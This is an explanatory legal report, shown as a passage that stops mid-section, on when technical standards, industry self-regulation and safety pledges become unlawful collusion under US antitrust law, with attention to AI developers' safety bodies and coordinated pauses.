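# When Shared Technical Standards and Industry Self-Regulation Become Collusion Under Antitrust Law

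## What antitrust law forbids, and how industries set their own rules

Antitrust law protects competition between companies. The central statute in the United States is the Sherman Act of 1890. The European Union and the United Kingdom have closely similar laws, called competition law. The most serious offence in all three systems is collusion, in which companies that should compete agree to limit how they compete, for example by fixing prices or dividing up customers.

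Competitors also make many agreements openly and lawfully. They write technical standards so that their products work together, set up bodies to police conduct in their industry, and warn one another of dangers. This involves rivals meeting to agree on how each will do business, as members of a cartel (a group of colluding competitors) also do. Whether an arrangement is lawful depends on what the companies agreed to, why they agreed to it, and how it affected competition.

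### What section 1 of the Sherman Act covers

Section 1 of the Sherman Act outlaws all contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade between the states or with other countries (FindLaw, *15 U.S.C. § 1*). Read literally, it would prohibit much of ordinary business. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal agencies that enforce antitrust law, points out in its guide to the statutes that even two people who form a partnership in some sense restrain trade, because they stop competing with each other. The Supreme Court therefore decided long ago that the Act prohibits only unreasonable restraints.

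Whoever brings a section 1 case must prove an agreement, meaning a shared commitment between separate companies, whether written, spoken or shown only by their conduct. A company that acts alone does not violate section 1, however much its decision hurts customers, though section 2 of the Act, which covers monopolisation, may still apply. The agreement must also impose an unreasonable restraint. A restraint is any term or practice that limits how the parties or others compete. Finally, the agreement must affect interstate or foreign commerce, which is rarely disputed in a national industry.

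A private plaintiff must also show an injury to its business or property that resulted from the loss of competition. Antitrust law gives no remedy to a manufacturer that lost sales because a new standard helped better products reach buyers.

Most of the argument in section 1 cases is about the word "unreasonable". Courts have three tests for it:

- **The per se rule** condemns some agreements, such as price fixing, without asking whether they did harm or had good reasons. Courts keep it for plain arrangements between competitors to fix prices, divide markets or rig bids, and usually for output restrictions too, in which competitors agree to make, sell, develop or release less than they otherwise would.
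- **The rule of reason** weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. It is the presumptive test, according to *Section 1 of the Sherman Act and the Per Se Rule*, a chapter in a handbook on cartels, and it governs most cases.
- **Quick look** is a shortened rule of reason, for restraints whose harm to competition is obvious from their kind. The Supreme Court, in a 1999 passage that Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, quotes, described cases in which someone with "even a rudimentary understanding of economics" could see that customers would suffer. The defendants must then offer a procompetitive justification, a reason the law accepts because the restraint improves competition, for instance by raising quality or informing buyers.

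A defendant under the per se rule may offer no justification at all, so the two sides often fight hardest over which test applies.

### Who can bring a case, and what they can obtain

Four groups enforce the law, with different powers. Collins (2022), in teaching material for Georgetown University's law school, divides them roughly as follows. (An injunction is a court order to stop or change some conduct.)

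| Who brings the case | Criminal penalties | Injunctions or similar orders | Damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Justice | Yes | Yes | Only where the federal government itself suffered the loss |
| Federal Trade Commission | No | Yes | No |
| State attorneys general | Under state law | Yes | Yes, for residents or for the state as a buyer |
| Customers, rivals and other private parties | No | Yes | Yes |

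Criminal penalties under the Act reach $100 million for a corporation and, for an individual, a $1 million fine, ten years in prison, or both. Every violation is technically a felony, but in practice the Department of Justice reserves criminal prosecution for "naked" or per se unlawful restraints, according to its archived manual, *Antitrust Statutes*. Its recent cases fit that description. The law firm Morrison Foerster's review of the third quarter, *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026), lists a jury conviction for bid rigging and a guilty plea over rigged bids in the cattle insemination business, both very different from engineers arguing over a specification.

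State attorneys general can matter as much as the federal agencies in antitrust enforcement. In the same quarter, a federal court let a bipartisan coalition of these attorneys general proceed with claims against three landlords and RealPage, whose software recommends rents.

A standards body is most likely to be sued by a private party, though. Businesses and individuals seeking damages bring most antitrust suits, according to the FTC. The plaintiff may be a customer who paid too much, or a rival whose product a standard has shut out of the market. Private parties cannot sue under the FTC Act, the separate statute against unfair methods of competition, so they rely on the Sherman Act and on the Clayton Act of 1914, which lets them recover damages.

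A private plaintiff who wins recovers three times the proven loss, known as treble damages, and the defendant also pays the plaintiff's lawyers. These rules are meant to make costly litigation worth undertaking, according to a government paper on the FTC's website. *Rethinking the Key Role of Private Antitrust Enforcement* (Lancieri, 2026) proposes stricter rules on motions in such cases but would keep treble damages and fee awards.

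Each company in an antitrust conspiracy is liable for the full damages, so one that played a small part can owe far more than it gained. Suppose three companies collude and their customers prove a loss of $50 million. The court triples this to $150 million, and the customers may collect the entire sum from any one of the three. In *Texas Industries v. Radcliff Materials* (1981), the Supreme Court held that the company that pays has no right under federal antitrust law to make the others contribute. If one of the three settles early for $10 million, the court subtracts that from the $150 million, and either of the other two can end up owing the remaining $140 million.

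Rules this severe can deter companies from lawful cooperation. *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (Brookings, 2024) notes that the Supreme Court raised this concern in *United States v. United States Gypsum Co.*, a 1978 criminal case. The Court worried that businesses unsure of what the law prohibited would avoid useful conduct that came close to it. Clearer guidance would help, and in February 2026 the FTC and the Justice Department opened an inquiry into what new guidance on collaboration between competitors should cover.

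### How industries write their own rules

A technical standard lets products from different companies work together. A mobile phone, for example, works on a network that another company built, and keeps working abroad, because both follow the same published specification for signals, frequencies and identification. Phone makers, chip designers, equipment suppliers and network operators write the current specifications together through 3GPP, a partnership of standards bodies. Buyers benefit because they can change phones without changing networks, and because makers whose phones all work on the same networks have to compete on price and quality. Brookings cites the move from 1G to 5G as evidence that a standard can keep up with a fast-moving technology.

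Somebody has to choose what goes into a technical specification. In 2016 the companies in 3GPP had to pick the error-correcting codes for 5G, which let a phone repair a garbled signal. They chose one family of codes, favoured by Qualcomm and others, for user data, and another, favoured by Huawei, for control signals. Companies that had spent years on one method were voting on whether the whole industry would use it. A company that loses such a vote may have to redesign its products or pay a rival for a licence.

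3GPP has an unusually wide reach, but its purpose is common. Hovenkamp (2026), in *Antitrust and AI's Threat to Humanity*, puts the number of private standards bodies in the United States at about 600. Some have only private members, while others also involve federal, state or local governments. For example, the National Fire Protection Association helps local governments develop building codes.

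Other organisations do related work, and a single body may do several kinds. A trade association represents the companies in one industry and may gather statistics, speak to government and publish codes of practice. A certification scheme tests products against a standard and lets those that pass carry a mark. The National Sanitation Foundation's standards for commercial refrigerators let manufacturers know what requirements to meet before they put a product on sale, and gave states criteria for their own safety rules.

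A self-regulatory body sets rules of conduct for an industry's members and may enforce them. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) does this for American brokerage firms, and the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees it. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, an industry-led group, writes policies to prevent blackouts and is overseen by a federal energy regulator.

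Many of these rules are voluntary in name only. Insurers sometimes refuse to cover products that don't meet an approved standard, as Hovenkamp notes, and a state may copy the standard into law. A product that doesn't meet the standard may then have no market, however good it is.

That reach is one reason enforcers worry. A body that covers an entire industry will typically have market power, the ability to profitably raise prices or lower quality despite losing some customers. Its members can use a standard to keep out a cheaper rival. The meetings are another reason, since they give competitors' staff a regular occasion to discuss prices, costs or launch dates. A rule about what members may sell can also become an output restriction. Hovenkamp supports properly constructed standard setting for AI, but he does not trust competitors to decide by agreement alone how much to produce or invent.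 They would choose the amount that maximises profit, which in his view would almost certainly be much less than the best amount for everyone else.

FTC chair Andrew Ferguson expressed a related suspicion about AI companies in September 2026, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. He doubted the sincerity of those that ask Washington for more safety regulation while seeking antitrust exemptions so that they can agree on limits to development. Anthropic described the problem differently in a 2024 submission to a federal agency, which Felstead quotes. It said that clarity on antitrust would help determine whether and how AI laboratories can work together on safety standards.

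### The Frontier Model Forum

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, already have an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. It is a non-profit funded by its members' fees, and members' representatives sit on its board.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* lists three tasks for the organization: identifying best practices and supporting the development of standards, advancing the science of AI safety and security, and helping information flow between industry, government, universities and civil society. Policing its members is not among them. The Forum concentrates on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats and on advanced cyberattacks.

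Most of the Frontier Model Forum's visible work is technical writing. Its *Publications* for 2026 include briefs on security practices for AI agents, on incident reporting, and on the risks of combining agents with biological tools. The Forum also took part in a congressional hearing on AI security in June 2026, although it says it does no lobbying. Since March 2025, its members have had an agreement to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. The Forum also makes grants for safety research.

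To join the Frontier Model Forum, a company must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, has a track record of safety, and intends to contribute, according to the Forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025). A frontier model must outperform every model that has been in wide use for at least twelve months, so the standard rises as the technology improves. There are sound reasons for these conditions, but antitrust lawyers look closely at conditions on joining a group of competitors.

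A body with more authority may follow. On 15 September 2026, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* described a plan to launch it without government oversight by the end of the year or early in 2027. It is provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. According to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, its standards would cover how developers test models before release, how they report safety incidents, and how outside auditors earn certification; its enforcement powers were still unknown. The three companies modeled the body on FINRA and at first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order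 to provide it did not win enough support inside the Trump administration. Without that oversight, the body would lack the main feature that distinguishes FINRA from a purely private association.

### The short answer, and the questions behind it

Bodies like these can be collusive, but most are not. According to Hovenkamp, courts nearly always approve a reasonable standard-setting process, and they judge genuine standard setting under the rule of reason. Antitrust problems arise when the process is a cover for a cartel, or when members manipulate it to exclude a product without good cause.

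A court deciding whether an industry body is lawful first asks whether separate companies agreed on anything. If they did, it must choose a legal test and decide whether safety can count as a defence. Much then depends on the kind of restraint. The companies may have written a standard that keeps out a rival's product, adopted a code or membership rule and refused to deal with outsiders, or exchanged information about the safety of their models. Or they may have promised to develop less, or more slowly, the issue in the 2026 lawsuit *Buist v. Anthropic*. A company that also does business in Europe must consider similar questions under European Union and United Kingdom law, where some of the answers differ. If doubt remains, its lawyers look for a statute or an agency's assurance that would protect the arrangement, and for ways to design the body so that its founders can defend it.

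## Whether there is an agreement at all

Suppose an AI developer decides on its own not to release any model until outside experts have checked whether it could help someone build a weapon. Section 1 of the Sherman Act does not apply, because there is no agreement with another company. If two developers promise each other to follow that policy, they have an agreement, and a court can then consider whether it is reasonable. The written policies might be identical in both cases, but the promise takes away some of each developer's freedom to change its policy.

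The agreement need not be legally enforceable. The Supreme Court asks whether the companies' conduct came "from independent decision or from an agreement, tacit or express". A tacit agreement is one the companies never put into words, which makes it hard to tell from ordinary rivalry. Companies with few competitors watch one another closely and often do the same thing. Two petrol stations on opposite corners may match each other's prices every morning without agreeing to. Lawyers call this conscious parallelism, and it is lawful.

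Direct evidence would settle whether the companies had an agreement. In a case about investors and coal, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas, in its *Memorandum Opinion and Order on Motions to Dismiss* (2025), gives as examples a recorded call in which competitors fix prices and an employee's admission that the companies met and agreed to raise them. Plaintiffs rarely have such evidence, so most must ask the court to infer an agreement from what the companies did.

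### Parallel conduct, and what a plaintiff must add

In *Theatre Enterprises v. Paramount* (1954), the owner of a suburban cinema in Baltimore asked the major film distributors for newly released films. They all refused and kept new releases for the downtown cinemas. A jury found no conspiracy, and the Supreme Court upheld the verdict. Downtown cinemas drew bigger audiences, so each distributor had its own reason to refuse, whatever the others did. The Court said that parallel behaviour could count as evidence of an agreement but did not prove one by itself.

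*Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) applied the same idea to the complaint, the document that starts a lawsuit. Customers of the regional telephone companies alleged that the companies had agreed to stay out of one another's territories. The Court ordered the case dismissed because the complaint described only parallel conduct and asserted a conspiracy. Each company might have preferred its home territory, where it had long been a monopoly. Since *Twombly*, a complaint must contain facts that make an agreement plausible, not just conceivable. If a complaint survives, the plaintiff can demand the defendants' emails and files, and the Court worried that the expense would push even innocent companies to settle.

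Plaintiffs can still meet that standard. Law360's *Hess, Pioneer, Others Can't Duck Shale Oil Price-Fix Claims* reports that a federal judge in New Mexico allowed the core of a case to proceed in which oil companies are alleged to have conspired to slow shale production and raise prices.

The classic example of facts that do support an inference of agreement is *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939). The manager of a powerful Texas cinema chain wrote to eight film distributors, and each copy of the letter named all eight as recipients. He demanded that they require cheaper cinemas, which showed films later, to charge at least 25 cents in the evening and to stop offering two films for one ticket. The distributors largely complied. The government had no evidence that they had discussed the letter, but the Supreme Court upheld the finding of a conspiracy. Each distributor knew that the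 others had received the same proposal. Each would have risked losing business by complying alone but stood to gain if all complied. The new terms also broke sharply with past practice.

Courts now call such additional facts "plus factors". The Texas court lists several, including a common motive, conduct against a company's own interest unless its rivals join in, opportunities to conspire, a market structure that favours collusion, false explanations, and signals between competitors. Motive and opportunity are weaker evidence than conduct against self-interest, because nearly every company would like higher prices and nearly every trade association gives its members opportunities to conspire. Conduct that makes sense only if rivals do the same is much harder to explain innocently.

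*Matsushita v. Zenith* (1986) concerned a later stage, when a judge decides whether the evidence justifies a trial. American television makers accused Japanese manufacturers of conspiring for about two decades to sell at a loss in the United States and drive the American companies out of business. The Supreme Court doubted that anyone would accept such long losses for such an uncertain reward. It held that a plaintiff needs evidence that tends to exclude the possibility that the companies acted independently, and that an economically implausible theory needs more persuasive evidence than usual. An AI developer that delays a model because it fears lawsuits has the kind of independent reason that *Matsushita* protects. A developer that halts its most profitable work, knowing that any rival that continues will overtake it, will find it harder to give such a reason.

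### When an association's decision is its members' agreement

Industry bodies are usually separate legal entities, and a company can't conspire with itself. A standards body might therefore argue that its rules are its own decisions and involve no agreement between its members.

The Supreme Court unanimously rejected a similar argument in *American Needle v. National Football League* (2010). The league's 32 teams, each separately owned, licensed their logos through a jointly controlled company. In 2000 that company gave Reebok an exclusive licence to make branded caps, and American Needle, another manufacturer, lost its licence. The league claimed that it acted as a single business when licensing the logos. But the teams competed with one another for fans, players and merchandise sales, and each had its own interests in licensing decisions. The Court's test was whether the arrangement, whatever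 its legal form, joined separate decision-makers who would otherwise have competed. It sent the case back for a lower court to judge the licence under the rule of reason.

The same reasoning applies to a non-profit whose board consists of competitors' employees. If the board adopts a rule on when members may release models, a court can treat the rule as an agreement between the members. *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation* likewise treats a professional body's ban on building unsafe AI as an agreement between competitors, and argues only about which test a court should apply.

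Membership alone proves much less. The federal appeals court covering Texas has said more than once that a trade association is not by its nature a "walking conspiracy". In the *Musical Instruments* litigation (2015), another appeals court upheld the dismissal of a case against guitar makers that had adopted similar rules on minimum advertised prices while attending the same trade association's meetings. The court reasoned that going to meetings where people exchange information and argue for strategies does not by itself suggest an illegal agreement. The plaintiff has to connect each defendant to the scheme, for example through a vote, an assurance to a rival, or compliance with a plan that the company knew others had been asked to join.

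A plaintiff also has to prove that the agreement covers the conduct it is challenging. For example, members of the Frontier Model Forum have agreed to share certain information about threats. That is an agreement under section 1, but it is not an agreement to delay products, so a plaintiff alleging one would need separate evidence.

### Offers made in public

Companies can reach an agreement without meeting. An executive might announce on a call with investors that the company will raise prices if its main rival does, and the rival might raise its prices the next week. A plaintiff would call this an offer and an acceptance. The defendants would reply that investors are entitled to know the company's plans, and that the rival merely reacted to public news.

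In 2008, AirTran's chief executive told investors on a call that the airline was ready to charge for a first checked bag but had held back, mainly because Delta, its largest competitor in Atlanta, did not charge. Delta introduced a fee within weeks, and AirTran followed. Passengers sued, and their complaint survived a motion to dismiss. The airlines won without a trial, but only after years of litigation over a few sentences on that call. Delta had just merged with Northwest, which already charged the fee, so it had its own reason to adopt one.

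If the rival ignores the offer, there is no agreement and so no violation of section 1. The FTC can still challenge the offer as an "invitation to collude" under section 5 of its own Act, which does not require an agreement. It did so against Valassis, one of only two big American publishers of the coupon booklets that come with newspapers. In 2004, during a price war, Valassis's chief executive told investors that the company would stop undercutting its rival to win customers from it and would raise prices to a stated level, but would go back to competing for those customers if the rival did not reciprocate. The FTC concluded that he was addressing the rival, and Valassis settled in 2006.

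The FTC's case against U-Haul, settled in 2010, involved both private and public messages. According to the FTC, U-Haul's chief executive instructed managers to tell Budget, a competing truck-rental company, about U-Haul's higher rates and encourage it to match them. He later said on an investor call that U-Haul would keep its rates up for a while to give its competitor time to follow.

Both companies settled without admitting a violation, so no court ruled on the FTC's theory. The orders required them to stop but imposed no fines. Because only the FTC can enforce section 5, a company whose invitation goes unanswered faces little direct penalty. The risk grows if a rival later appears to accept, because a plaintiff can then use the invitation as evidence of an agreement under section 1.

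### Agreements that run through a third party

Competitors can also agree through someone who deals with each of them separately. Lawyers call this a hub-and-spoke arrangement, in which the go-between is the hub and its contracts with the competitors are the spokes. Such contracts are common and usually harmless, since many companies use the same supplier or accountant. The competitors have agreed with one another only if there is also a "rim", an understanding that connects them. In *Interstate Circuit*, the letter that named all eight distributors helped create that understanding.

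In the 1990s, the retailer Toys "R" Us wanted toy makers to stop selling their popular toys to discount warehouse clubs. None wanted to give up those sales while its rivals kept them, so Toys "R" Us passed assurances from one manufacturer to the next that the others were joining. The FTC found that the manufacturers had agreed among themselves, and an appeals court upheld the finding in 2000. In the guitar makers' case, a large retailer also pressed each manufacturer to adopt its pricing rules. The plaintiffs lost because each manufacturer had a good reason to please an important customer whether or not its rivals did so.

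In AI, the hub might be an auditor. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, considers a coordinated pause in which each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor. The auditor tests every company's models, and if one company's model fails, the others can be required to stop work on similar models. He thinks this is easier to defend than a pact signed by all the developers, but still risky, because one company's result restricts what another may produce.

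If an auditor tests a developer's model and the result affects only that developer, the contracts have no obvious rim, meaning an agreement among the developers themselves. But a developer that agrees to stop its own work when a rival's model fails must know that the rival has accepted a similar term, and probably would not have signed otherwise. A court could infer an agreement from that even if the companies never spoke to each other.

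### Public pledges: Texas v. BlackRock

The most relevant recent ruling for companies that sign public pledges concerns climate change. In November 2024, Texas and ten other states, later joined by two more, sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, three of the world's largest asset managers. Together the three own between a quarter and a third of the shares in most large publicly traded American coal producers. The states allege that the managers agreed to use those holdings to press the producers to mine less coal. The Texas Attorney General's Office called the three a cartel. BlackRock called the theory "absurd" and State Street called the case "baseless", according to ESG Today's *Vanguard Pays $29.5 Million to Settle Multi-State Anti-ESG Lawsuit*.

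Much of the alleged agreement was public. All three managers joined the Net Zero Asset Managers initiative, BlackRock and Vanguard on the same day and State Street a few weeks later. Its members pledged to aim for net zero emissions across everything they managed by 2050 or sooner. BlackRock and State Street had also joined a second initiative, Climate Action 100+. The states say the managers then pressed coal producers in meetings or voted against their directors. According to the complaint, the producers' output fell by 18 to 19 per cent between 2019 and 2022, while average prices rose by 21 to 25 per cent.

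On 1 August 2025 the judge largely denied the managers' motion to dismiss, though he called the question of agreement "a close call". He found no direct evidence of an agreement. He reasoned that a company that signs a public initiative makes a commitment to the public, not necessarily to the other signatories, and that even the states accepted that some signatories had no part in the alleged conspiracy. But he found enough circumstantial evidence in the managers' parallel conduct and three "plus factors": a shared moral motive to fight climate change, a financial motive, and an alleged agreement to make the coal companies disclose their production plans.

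The managers compared the initiatives to ordinary trade associations. The judge answered that the initiatives had asked members for commitments that threatened the entire coal industry. The managers had taken part to different degrees. Vanguard, for instance, never joined Climate Action 100+. This did not help them, because people who knowingly join a conspiracy are liable even if others do more. The managers also pointed to statements that they would continue to act independently. The judge left that dispute for later because at this stage he had to assume that the states' allegations were true.

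A moral motive is weak evidence of agreement, since an investor who sincerely worries about the climate may act on that worry whatever other investors do. The judge's point about leverage is stronger, because each manager was more likely to change a coal company's behaviour if the other two pushed in the same direction. The judge also found that signing a pledge was not direct evidence of agreement, yet called the decisions to join, with the goals that came with them, "strong evidence" of a common scheme. Both can be true, because circumstantial evidence can be strong, but this gives little guidance to a company deciding whether to sign a pledge.

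Nobody has yet proved the central facts. S&P Global (2025) reported that broader economic and logistical forces appeared to have held back American coal production. In February 2026 Vanguard settled with the states for $29.5 million while denying that it had broken the law. According to the Climate Litigation Database's *Texas v. BlackRock, Inc.*, the settlement also bars Vanguard for five years from taking part in any organisation that requires members to commit to climate goals. No court had imposed this restriction before the settlement.

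BlackRock and State Street continued to contest the case, asking for judgment on part of it in March 2026 and arguing by May that too many other markets and companies stood between their investments and household electricity bills, according to Law360's *State of Texas/Ken Paxton Aty General et al v. BlackRock, Inc*. The states replied that only Iowa and Nebraska were seeking damages for indirect buyers, according to MLex's *State plaintiffs oppose judgment in US ESG antitrust litigation* (2026). The outlook is less certain because Texas's incoming attorney general, Nathan Johnson, intends to review all of his predecessor's lawsuits and has signalled that he will drop some of the more controversial ones, according to Klibanoff, Runnels and colleagues (2026) in *Paxton dropping suits as he prepares to leave office*.

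### Three cases from AI

AI developers have separately published similar safety policies, including Anthropic in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Each policy describes the dangerous capabilities the company will test for and what it will do if it finds them. Under *Theatre Enterprises* and *Twombly*, this resemblance alone is not enough to establish an agreement. Each company had its own reasons to publish, including pressure from governments and customers, and could read its rivals' published policies.

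The answer could change if the developers exchanged drafts, settled on the same threshold for halting work, and announced it on the same day. The case would then resemble *Interstate Circuit*, particularly if the threshold would ruin a company that observed it alone. Clauses about rivals are harder to judge. In April 2025 OpenAI said that it might adjust its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Independent companies adjust to their competitors all the time, and OpenAI does not ask rivals to promise anything in the clause, although a suspicious reader could see the clause as a warning to them.

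**One developer says it expects to slow down if its rivals do.** In a 2026 essay, Anthropic's institute wrote that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if other leading developers verifiably did the same. This statement alone is not an agreement. The FTC could ask whether it is an invitation to collude, since it concerns output and depends on what competitors do. But it differs from the Valassis call in important ways. Valassis named a price and said what would happen if its one rival refused. Anthropic described what it expected to do under a verification system that does not yet exist, and its essay also addressed policymakers and the public. Felstead quotes an older conditional promise from OpenAI's charter, to stop competing with and start helping a safety-conscious project that comes close to building human-level AI before OpenAI does.

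The risk grows when rivals reply. If a second developer publicly accepts the idea and both then slow down, a plaintiff can present the exchange as an offer and an acceptance, which is why public statements matter so much in *Buist v. Anthropic*. The defendants' best evidence would be records from the time showing that each company had its own reasons for its decision. If nobody has slowed down, the plaintiff must rely on the statements alone to show an agreement, and companies often express support for an idea without committing to it.

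**Developers sign a common text.** In May 2024, sixteen companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul. The companies promised to define which risks they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. The reasoning in *Texas v. BlackRock* supports arguments both for and against finding an agreement. The signatories made their promises to governments and the public, and each sets its own thresholds, so the text may contain no promise from one company to another. But some of the promises concern output, and a court that followed the Texas judge could count the signatures as circumstantial evidence of an agreement.

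Developers would have much less room to deny an agreement if the text made each one's duty depend on the others' compliance. Felstead points out that the features that would make a pause work, such as notification, verification and consequences for leaving, would also prove that an agreement exists and what its terms are. Developers that signed such a text would probably lose on the question of agreement and have to defend the restraint itself.

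## Which legal test applies, and whether safety counts as a defence

Once a plaintiff has proved an agreement, the outcome depends largely on how closely the court examines it. Under the per se rule, the plaintiff has to prove little more than what the companies agreed to. Under the rule of reason, plaintiffs usually lose. According to a brief that the Supreme Court cited in 2021, defendants won 809 of 897 rule-of-reason decisions since 1977, or 90 per cent, because the plaintiff had not shown a substantial harm to competition.

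### How courts choose the test

Courts apply the per se rule to kinds of agreement they already know to be harmful. In *United States v. Topco Associates* (1972), the Supreme Court said that judges classify a practice this way only after considerable experience with it. Judges do not study each agreement between competitors to fix prices or limit output, because such agreements are so likely to do harm.

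But some agreements set a price and also create something useful. In the 1970s, thousands of songwriters licensed their music to broadcasters through two organisations, ASCAP and BMI. Each sold stations a blanket licence to play any song in the organisation's catalogue for a single fee. The television network CBS called this price fixing, because songwriters who would otherwise compete were charging one price together. In *Broadcast Music v. CBS* (1979), the Supreme Court accepted that they were literally fixing a price but refused to apply the per se rule. A station could hardly negotiate with every songwriter before every broadcast, so the blanket licence was in effect a new product that no songwriter could sell alone. Songwriters also remained free to license their songs individually. The licence later survived under the rule of reason.

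Three years later, doctors in Arizona were less successful in defending an agreement on maximum fees for certain insured patients, which they said kept medical costs down. In *Arizona v. Maricopa County Medical Society* (1982), the Court applied the per se rule because each doctor was selling the same services as before and the agreement had created nothing new.

The problem arose again in college football, in *National Collegiate Athletic Association v. Board of Regents* (1984). The National Collegiate Athletic Association (NCAA), which writes the rules for most American college sport, limited how many games could be televised, allowed each college no more than six appearances in two years, and in effect fixed the price of each game. When a group of big football colleges negotiated a more generous contract with another network, the NCAA threatened to punish any that went through with it,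 and two universities sued. The Court found both price fixing and an output restriction, which are normally unlawful per se, but applied the rule of reason because colleges cannot play one another without agreeing on the size of the field, who may play and much else. Some restraints were therefore essential "if the product is to be available at all". The U.S. Department of Justice, which supported the universities, had also argued against the per se rule.

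The NCAA still lost, because football can be played without a cap on broadcasts and the trial court had found that many more games would be televised if there were no cap. The Court also held that a plain limit on price or output needs a justification even if the plaintiff has not proved market power.

Judges' inexperience is a reason to hesitate before condemning a new kind of restraint under the per se rule, but it gives little protection to an old kind of restraint, such as a promise to produce less, in a new industry like AI. Felstead lists judges' lack of experience with an arrangement among the grounds for not applying the rule, and cites *Board of Regents*. But the Court said in that case that its choice of test did not rest on inexperience.

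*California Dental Association v. FTC* (1999) shows how obvious the harm has to be before a quick look is enough. About three-quarters of California's practising dentists belonged to the association, whose code prohibited false or misleading advertising. In practice, the association stopped members from advertising low fees or general discounts without extensive supporting detail, and from making claims about quality. The FTC condemned these restrictions after a quick look, but the Supreme Court decided, by five votes to four, that they needed a fuller examination. Patients find it hard to judge a dentist's work or check an advertisement, so a rule against misleading claims might help them choose. Since the restrictions could have either helped or harmed patients, the FTC needed evidence, and an appeals court later found that it had too little.

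Quick-look review can also favour defendants, because some restraints are obviously harmless. The Congressional Research Service's *National Collegiate Athletic Association v. Alston* (2021) describes a sliding scale in which courts examine a restraint more closely when its effect is less obvious.

Most standard setting gets the full rule of reason, for much the same reasons as the blanket licence and the rules of football. Phone makers have to agree on how their phones send signals, but each still decides how many phones to make and what to charge. If the members of a standards body also agreed on a minimum price, or agreed not to launch products before a certain date, a court could apply the per se rule to that part of the arrangement, even if they called it a standard.

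### Who has to prove what

The leading modern account of the rule of reason comes from another case about college sport, *National Collegiate Athletic Association v. Alston* (2021). Athletes challenged the NCAA's limits on what colleges could give them. The trial court left most of the limits in place but struck down those on benefits related to education, such as scholarships for graduate school. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld that decision. The burden of proof passes back and forth between the two sides:

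1. **The plaintiff proves harm.** It must show a substantial harm to competition in a particular market. Direct evidence might be that prices rose or that output fell. Without such evidence, the plaintiff can show that the defendants have market power and that the restraint is likely to harm competition. In *Alston* the NCAA did not dispute its power over the market for college athletes, and its rules held their pay below the competitive level.
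2. **The defendants prove a procompetitive justification.** The NCAA argued that fans value college sport partly because the players are not professionals, so limits on pay keep up demand. The trial court found some truth in this. The Supreme Court warned, however, that defendants cannot make a restraint lawful by calling it a feature of their product.
3. **The plaintiff shows that a less restrictive rule would work.** The trial court found that colleges could pay for graduate study without making their players look like professionals. The NCAA's limits were "patently and inexplicably stricter than is necessary".

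If the plaintiff cannot identify a less restrictive rule, some courts then weigh the harm against the benefit. The Court cautioned that the steps are not "a rote checklist", as the law firm Alston & Bird (2021) reported.

The plaintiff's alternative must be substantially less restrictive, and judges are supposed to leave businesses some room for judgement, so defendants do not have to choose the least restrictive rule possible. Constantine Cannon's *Supreme Court Slams NCAA's Procompetitive Rationale in Unanimous Ruling* notes that the opinion, although a clear win for the athletes, also warns courts against mistakenly condemning legitimate arrangements, which would discourage useful ones.

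Suppose the makers of home batteries agree to sell only models that have passed a fire test at one named laboratory. A small manufacturer sues because the laboratory's fees have raised prices across the market. The makers reply that buyers cannot judge fire risk themselves and buy more batteries once they trust them. That is a good justification, but the small manufacturer can reasonably answer that any competent laboratory could run the same test, and that competition between laboratories would lower the fees. The makers could lose over the choice of laboratory even if the court approved of the test itself.

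### Restraints that make a joint project possible

Companies sometimes have to limit competition between themselves to do something useful together. For example, a baker who sells her shop promises not to open another on the same street, because few people would pay full price for the business if she could take back the customers. Lawyers call such a limit an ancillary restraint when it is secondary to a genuine sale or joint project and reasonably necessary for it. Courts judge ancillary restraints under the rule of reason. A restraint with no such sale or project behind it is called "naked".

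In *Polk Bros. v. Forest City Enterprises* (1985), two retailers in Illinois agreed to build a store together. One sold appliances and furniture, the other sold building materials and tools, and each promised not to sell the other's goods there. Taken alone, that promise would divide a market, which is normally unlawful per se. But without it, each retailer might have refused to share a building with a rival that could win over the customers it attracted, and the promise helped create a new store. The court wrote that the rule of reason is the norm when "cooperation contributes to productivity through integration of efforts" (quoted in Felstead).

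Two AI developers that test each other's unreleased models might promise not to copy what they learn. Neither would hand over a model otherwise, so the promise is probably ancillary. A promise to charge the same price for models that pass would be naked, because the testing works just as well without it. A coordinated pause is harder to defend as ancillary, because developers who promise only to stop work have no joint project for the promise to support. They would need to work together on something during the pause, such as investigating a dangerous capability, and show that they could not do it while development continued.

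### The engineers' ban on competitive bidding

The main obstacle to a safety defence is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society had 65,000 members, according to the appeals court's opinion. Section 11(c) of its code of ethics, adopted in 1964, forbade members to compete for work on price. A client had to choose an engineer before negotiating a fee. A client who disliked the fee could turn to another engineer, but could never compare prices first. The Department of Justice sued in 1972.

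According to *Engineering Ethics and Antitrust Law* (2025), NSPE's own account of the case, the society admitted that the rule limited price competition but argued that the public was better off with it. Engineers' fees made up only about 5 per cent of construction costs, while their work determined some 50 to 80 per cent of the cost of a typical building (CaseBriefsCo, *National Society Of Professional Engineers v. United States*). An engineer who had won a job with a low bid would be tempted to hurry the design. Specifying an expensive method of construction is often quicker than working out an efficient one, so the client might save a little on the fee and lose much more on the building. A hurried design might also be dangerous.

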